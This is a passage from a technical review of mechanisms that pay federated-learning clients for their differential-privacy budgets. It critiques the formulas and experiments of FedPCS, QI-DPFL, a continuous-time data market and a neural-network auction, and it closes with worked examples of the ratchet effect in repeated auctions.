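$$\sum_{t}\big[1-(1-x_i^t)^K\big]\big[p_t\rho_i^t-c_i(\rho_i^t)^2-(1-c_i)(\alpha_i^t)^2\big].$$

The first bracket is the client's chance of being among those selected. (It is correct only if the server can draw the same client twice, which it can't. With 100 equal clients and 80 places, the formula gives 55 percent, and the true chance is 80 percent.) The second bracket is the payment minus the privacy cost and a cost for using the factor $\alpha_i^t$, which the client chooses between 0 and 1. It determines the next budget:

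$$\rho_i^{t+1}=(1-\alpha_i^t)\,\bar\rho^{\,t}+\alpha_i^t\,\rho_i^t ,$$

where $\bar\rho^{\,t}$ is the average budget of all clients. The server's cost in round $t$ adds up two terms for each selected client:

$$\gamma\,\frac{\theta_i^2}{t\,m_i^2\,\rho_i^t}+(1-\gamma)\,p_t\,\rho_i^t .$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the client's share of all the data and $m_i$ is its number of records. The first term shrinks as $t$ grows. If clients could choose their budgets freely, the best price would fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt[3]{t}$, reaching about a third of its starting value by round 30. QI-DPFL's reward instead rises over the same 30 rounds because of how the paper defines the server's cost.

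The rule for the next budget leaves the price with little influence. Suppose three clients start with budgets of 1, 2 and 6, which average 3. Each client's next budget must fall between its current budget and 3. If every factor is one half, the next budgets are 2, 2.5 and 4.5. The highest budget can never rise and the lowest can never fall, whatever the server pays. If all clients start with the same budget, their budgets never change. The formula for the best price then divides by zero, yet Yuan and Wang use identical clients to derive the best number of clients to select.

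If clients could choose their privacy budgets freely, selecting clients by budget would help the server, because they would offer more to be chosen. With 100 identical clients, each would sell 31 percent more than at a plain posted price if the server selected 20 of them, and 25 percent more if it selected 80. A selected client's gain would be 10 percent smaller than at the posted price in the first case and 6 percent smaller in the second. Under random selection, a client's chance of being chosen is fixed, so it does best at $p/2c$, which is the budget Yuan and Wang derive as the social optimum. This contradicts their argument that random selection is inefficient because selfish clients would cut their budgets to the minimum.

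### Forecasting the average

A client in FedPCS needs to know $\bar\rho^{\,t}$ to work out both its chance of selection and its next budget, but it can't see its rivals' budgets. The mean-field approach gives it a fixed forecast of the average for every round. The forecast must then be consistent, meaning that clients who believe it behave in a way that makes it true. The server searches for such a forecast before training:

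1. Guess the average budget in each round, along with the prices and the clients' factors.
2. Work out every client's budgets from these guesses.
3. Update each client's factors to its best response, and update the server's prices.
4. Average the new budgets. If the average has moved by more than 0.001, repeat from step 2 with the new average.

In Yuan and Wang's runs, this mostly settled within five repetitions, but it can fail to settle even when a consistent forecast exists. Suppose 100 identical clinics share a pool of 200, and each has a privacy cost of $\rho^2$. A clinic that treats the average $a$ as fixed expects a payment of $2\rho/a$ and does best at $\rho=1/a$. The consistent forecast is 1, close to the exact equilibrium of 0.995. But a first guess of 2 leads to a budget of 0.5, which leads back to 2, and the guesses alternate forever. If each new guess is instead the midpoint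 between the last guess and the response to it, the guesses converge to 1, starting with 2, 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003.

With the forecast, clients don't need information about one another, but the server still needs every client's cost, or an estimate of it from earlier training. The clients also have to trust the server. Their next budgets depend partly on the average it announces, so it gets more accurate data if it announces 4 when the average is 3.

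### The FedPCS training runs

Yuan and Wang trained image classifiers on six data sets with 100 clients, selecting 20, 50 or 80 per round. They compared FedPCS with random selection and three other rules. AOCS favours clients with large updates, Fed-CBS balances the image classes, and DELTA favours clients whose updates are diverse. The table shows percentage accuracy when the server selected 20 clients per round and their data was uneven.

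| Data set | Rounds | Random | AOCS | Fed-CBS | DELTA | FedPCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 72.8 | 76.3 | 76.9 | 80.3 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 | 54.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| SVHN | 120 | 80.6 | 82.4 | 81.8 | 83.6 | 86.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 40.3 | 41.1 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 46.3 |
| CINIC-10 | 60 | 40.4 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 42.6 | 44.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 | 58.9 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 64.0 | 65.7 |

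FedPCS also came first with 50 and 80 clients and with evenly mixed data. It beat random selection by about 1 to 11 points and the best of the other rules by about 0.7 to 3.7 points.

The selection rule alone probably doesn't explain this. The server divides each selected client's update by that client's chance of selection, so that the model isn't biased towards clients picked often. This also magnifies the noise of rarely picked clients, who are the noisiest. If two clients hold equal amounts of data, their budgets are 1 and 4, and the server picks one per round, the expected noise is 2.1 times what it would be if both were equally likely to be picked. With equal amounts of data, unequal budgets always give more noise under this rule than under uniform random selection.

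The clients may simply have sold larger privacy budgets. In separate runs, Yuan and Wang capped the selected clients' total budget, lowering the cap from 700 to 300 on Fashion-MNIST and from 700 to 400 on Tiny-ImageNet. FedPCS used more of the capped budget than random selection did. They count this as efficiency, but it means that clients gave up more privacy, which would raise accuracy by itself. A fair test would compare the methods at equal total privacy loss.

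The server's cost was lowest under FedPCS on all six data sets, and its lead grew as the server selected more clients. That cost is calculated with the formula above, which FedPCS sets its price to minimise. It also depends on the clients' privacy costs, which Yuan and Wang drew at random between 0 and 1. If real clients' privacy costs were four times as high, each price would buy a quarter of the privacy budget, and the server's cost at the best posted price would rise by 59 percent under the error formula $A/\sum\rho_i$. The accuracy reached with any given set of budgets would not change. The runs are therefore evidence about which clients to train on and how much noise a model tolerates, but not about what a buyer would pay for those budgets.

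### Prices that change continuously

Bo and colleagues replace rounds with continuous time in their market of one buyer, a broker and many sellers. A seller's data quality $Q_i$ changes according to

$$dQ_i=\big[\alpha(\bar Q-Q_i)+\beta\tau_i\big]dt+\text{random shocks},$$

where $\bar Q$ is the market average and $\tau_i$ is the seller's effort. Changing the noise is only one of the ways in which a seller can adjust quality, alongside cleaning and merging data. At each moment the seller earns $a\,p\,Q_i-\tfrac b2Q_i^2-c\,\tau_i^2$ at the broker's price $p$. The mean-field step replaces $\bar Q$ with a path that depends only on the shocks all sellers share, and finds the path that a typical seller's best response reproduces.

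Bo and colleagues state that a seller's possible gain from deviating shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of sellers, but both halves of their proof establish only $1/\sqrt n$. With the 30 sellers in their simulation, the two rates differ by a factor of about 5.5.

In the simulation, both prices and the sellers' effort fall over time. Effort always ends at zero, because an improvement made just before the end comes too late to bring any benefit. By the paper's formulas, the buyer's starting price is −0.7 times the initial quality, and the broker's is −0.5 times. Both are positive because Bo and colleagues set the initial quality to −1. If they had set it to +1, both starting prices would have been negative, and sellers would have had to pay to hand over their data.

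The negative sign arises because the opening price can't affect quality that already exists, so the buyer wants that price as low as possible. Only later prices can encourage effort. If the buyer could replan halfway through, it would reset its price in the same way, so the solution works only if the buyer sticks to the plan it announced.

### An auction that a neural network learns

In *Privacy as Commodity*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) hold an auction in every round. Each client bids to sell some $\varepsilon$ and has a privacy cost of $v_i\varepsilon$. Neural networks take in all the bids and their average, and set each client's budget and payment. The networks are trained on simulated bids with three penalties. The first applies when a client could gain by lying, which is checked with a 25-step search for the most profitable false bid. The second applies when a payment doesn't cover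 the client's cost, and the third pulls payments towards the mean-field solution. Because the first penalty discourages profitable lies but doesn't rule them out, honest bidding is only approximately the best choice.

In the theory behind the design, the limit on what a client can gain by deviating is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of clients, so it is about 7 times lower with 500 clients than with 10. With 500 clients, the trained networks ran an auction about 90 to 100 times faster than the older mechanisms, which took around 0.15 seconds. The gap probably comes from the software, because one of the older mechanisms, PAC, only has to sort the clients' costs and find a cut-off, which a computer can do for 500 clients in far less than a millisecond.

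The next table shows the payments in one round and the final accuracy after 200 rounds with 100 clients. Privacy cost is the payments minus the clients' reported gains.

| Mechanism | Payments | Clients' privacy cost | Accuracy, MNIST (very uneven data) | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | 8.2 | 4.1 | 84.9% | 36.8% |
| CSRA | 31.8 | 2.3 | 80.2% | 27.4% |
| RegretNet | 49.2 | 12.8 | 86.3% | 36.6% |
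| Sun and colleagues' auction | 50.0 | 12.8 | 84.8% | 36.0% |
| No privacy noise | – | – | 85.7% | 36.7% |

Sun and colleagues treat high payments as a success, as they would be in an auction that sells goods, but here the buyer makes the payments. PAC got the same accuracy, within the spread between runs, for a sixth of the money. Every mechanism except CSRA also matched the accuracy of training without noise, so the buyer was paying for precision it didn't need on these tasks.

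Each auction ignores the privacy that clients sold in earlier rounds, which Sun and colleagues list as a limitation. They estimate that a client's total $\varepsilon$ over 200 rounds lies between about 2 and 100. Converting their noise rule to $\rho$ and adding up the rounds gives a range of about 1.5 to 330. They set $\delta$ to one over the number of clients, which is 0.01 here. Under the simplest composition rule, the $\delta$s also add up over the 200 rounds, and the total of 2 gives no privacy guarantee.

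### The ratchet problem

Honest bidding may also stop being the best choice when a single auction is repeated. A client that bids honestly reveals its cost, and the buyer can use that against it in the next round. Economists call this the ratchet effect, a term from planned economies, where planners raised a factory's target after the factory beat it.

Suppose the firm wants one unit of privacy budget from a clinic in each of two rounds, and each unit is worth 4 to the firm. The clinic's privacy cost is either 1 or 3 per unit, with equal probability, and only the clinic knows which. In a single round, if the firm offers 3, the clinic always sells and the firm makes a profit of 1. If the firm offers just above 1, the clinic sells half the time and the firm makes about 1.5 on average, so the firm chooses the lower price.

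With two rounds, the firm might offer 1 first, then 1 again if the clinic accepts and 3 if it refuses. If the clinic accepted every price that covered its cost, the firm would gain 3.5 on average. But a clinic with a cost of 1 gains nothing by accepting 1 in either round. If it refuses the first offer, it gets 3 in the second round and gains 2. So it refuses, and the firm gains only 1.

| Firm's offers | What a low-cost clinic does | Firm's average gain | Low-cost clinic's gain |
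|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in both rounds, as a binding promise | Sells twice | 3 | 0 |
| 3, then 1 | Sells twice | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1, then the best offer given the response | Sells in the first round half the time, and always in the second | 2.25 | 0 |
| 1, then 3 after a refusal | Refuses, then sells | 1 | 2 |

In the third row, the low-cost clinic refuses just often enough that the firm can't conclude much from a refusal, so the firm offers 1 again. The firm does best when it makes a binding promise not to change the price. Without one, its best plan is to pay 3 in the first round and learn nothing about the clinic's cost.

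The problem is smaller when one price applies to many suppliers, because each has little influence on it. Suppose forty identical clinics have quadratic costs in each round, and the firm uses their total sales in a trial round to set the price for the rest of training. If the others respond honestly, a clinic does best to hold back about 2 percent of its budget in the trial when one round follows, and about half when 29 rounds follow, because it then benefits from the higher price 29 times.

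QI-DPFL avoids the ratchet problem only by assuming that everyone knows the clients' privacy costs. A buyer without that knowledge can agree on terms for all of training before it starts, as JSAM does with its single payment and the token scheme does with its single level of $\varepsilon$. The buyer then can't raise its offer if the model turns out to need cleaner data. Alternatively, the buyer can use different suppliers in each round, so that no supplier's early sales affect their later price. This also spreads the privacy loss over more people.
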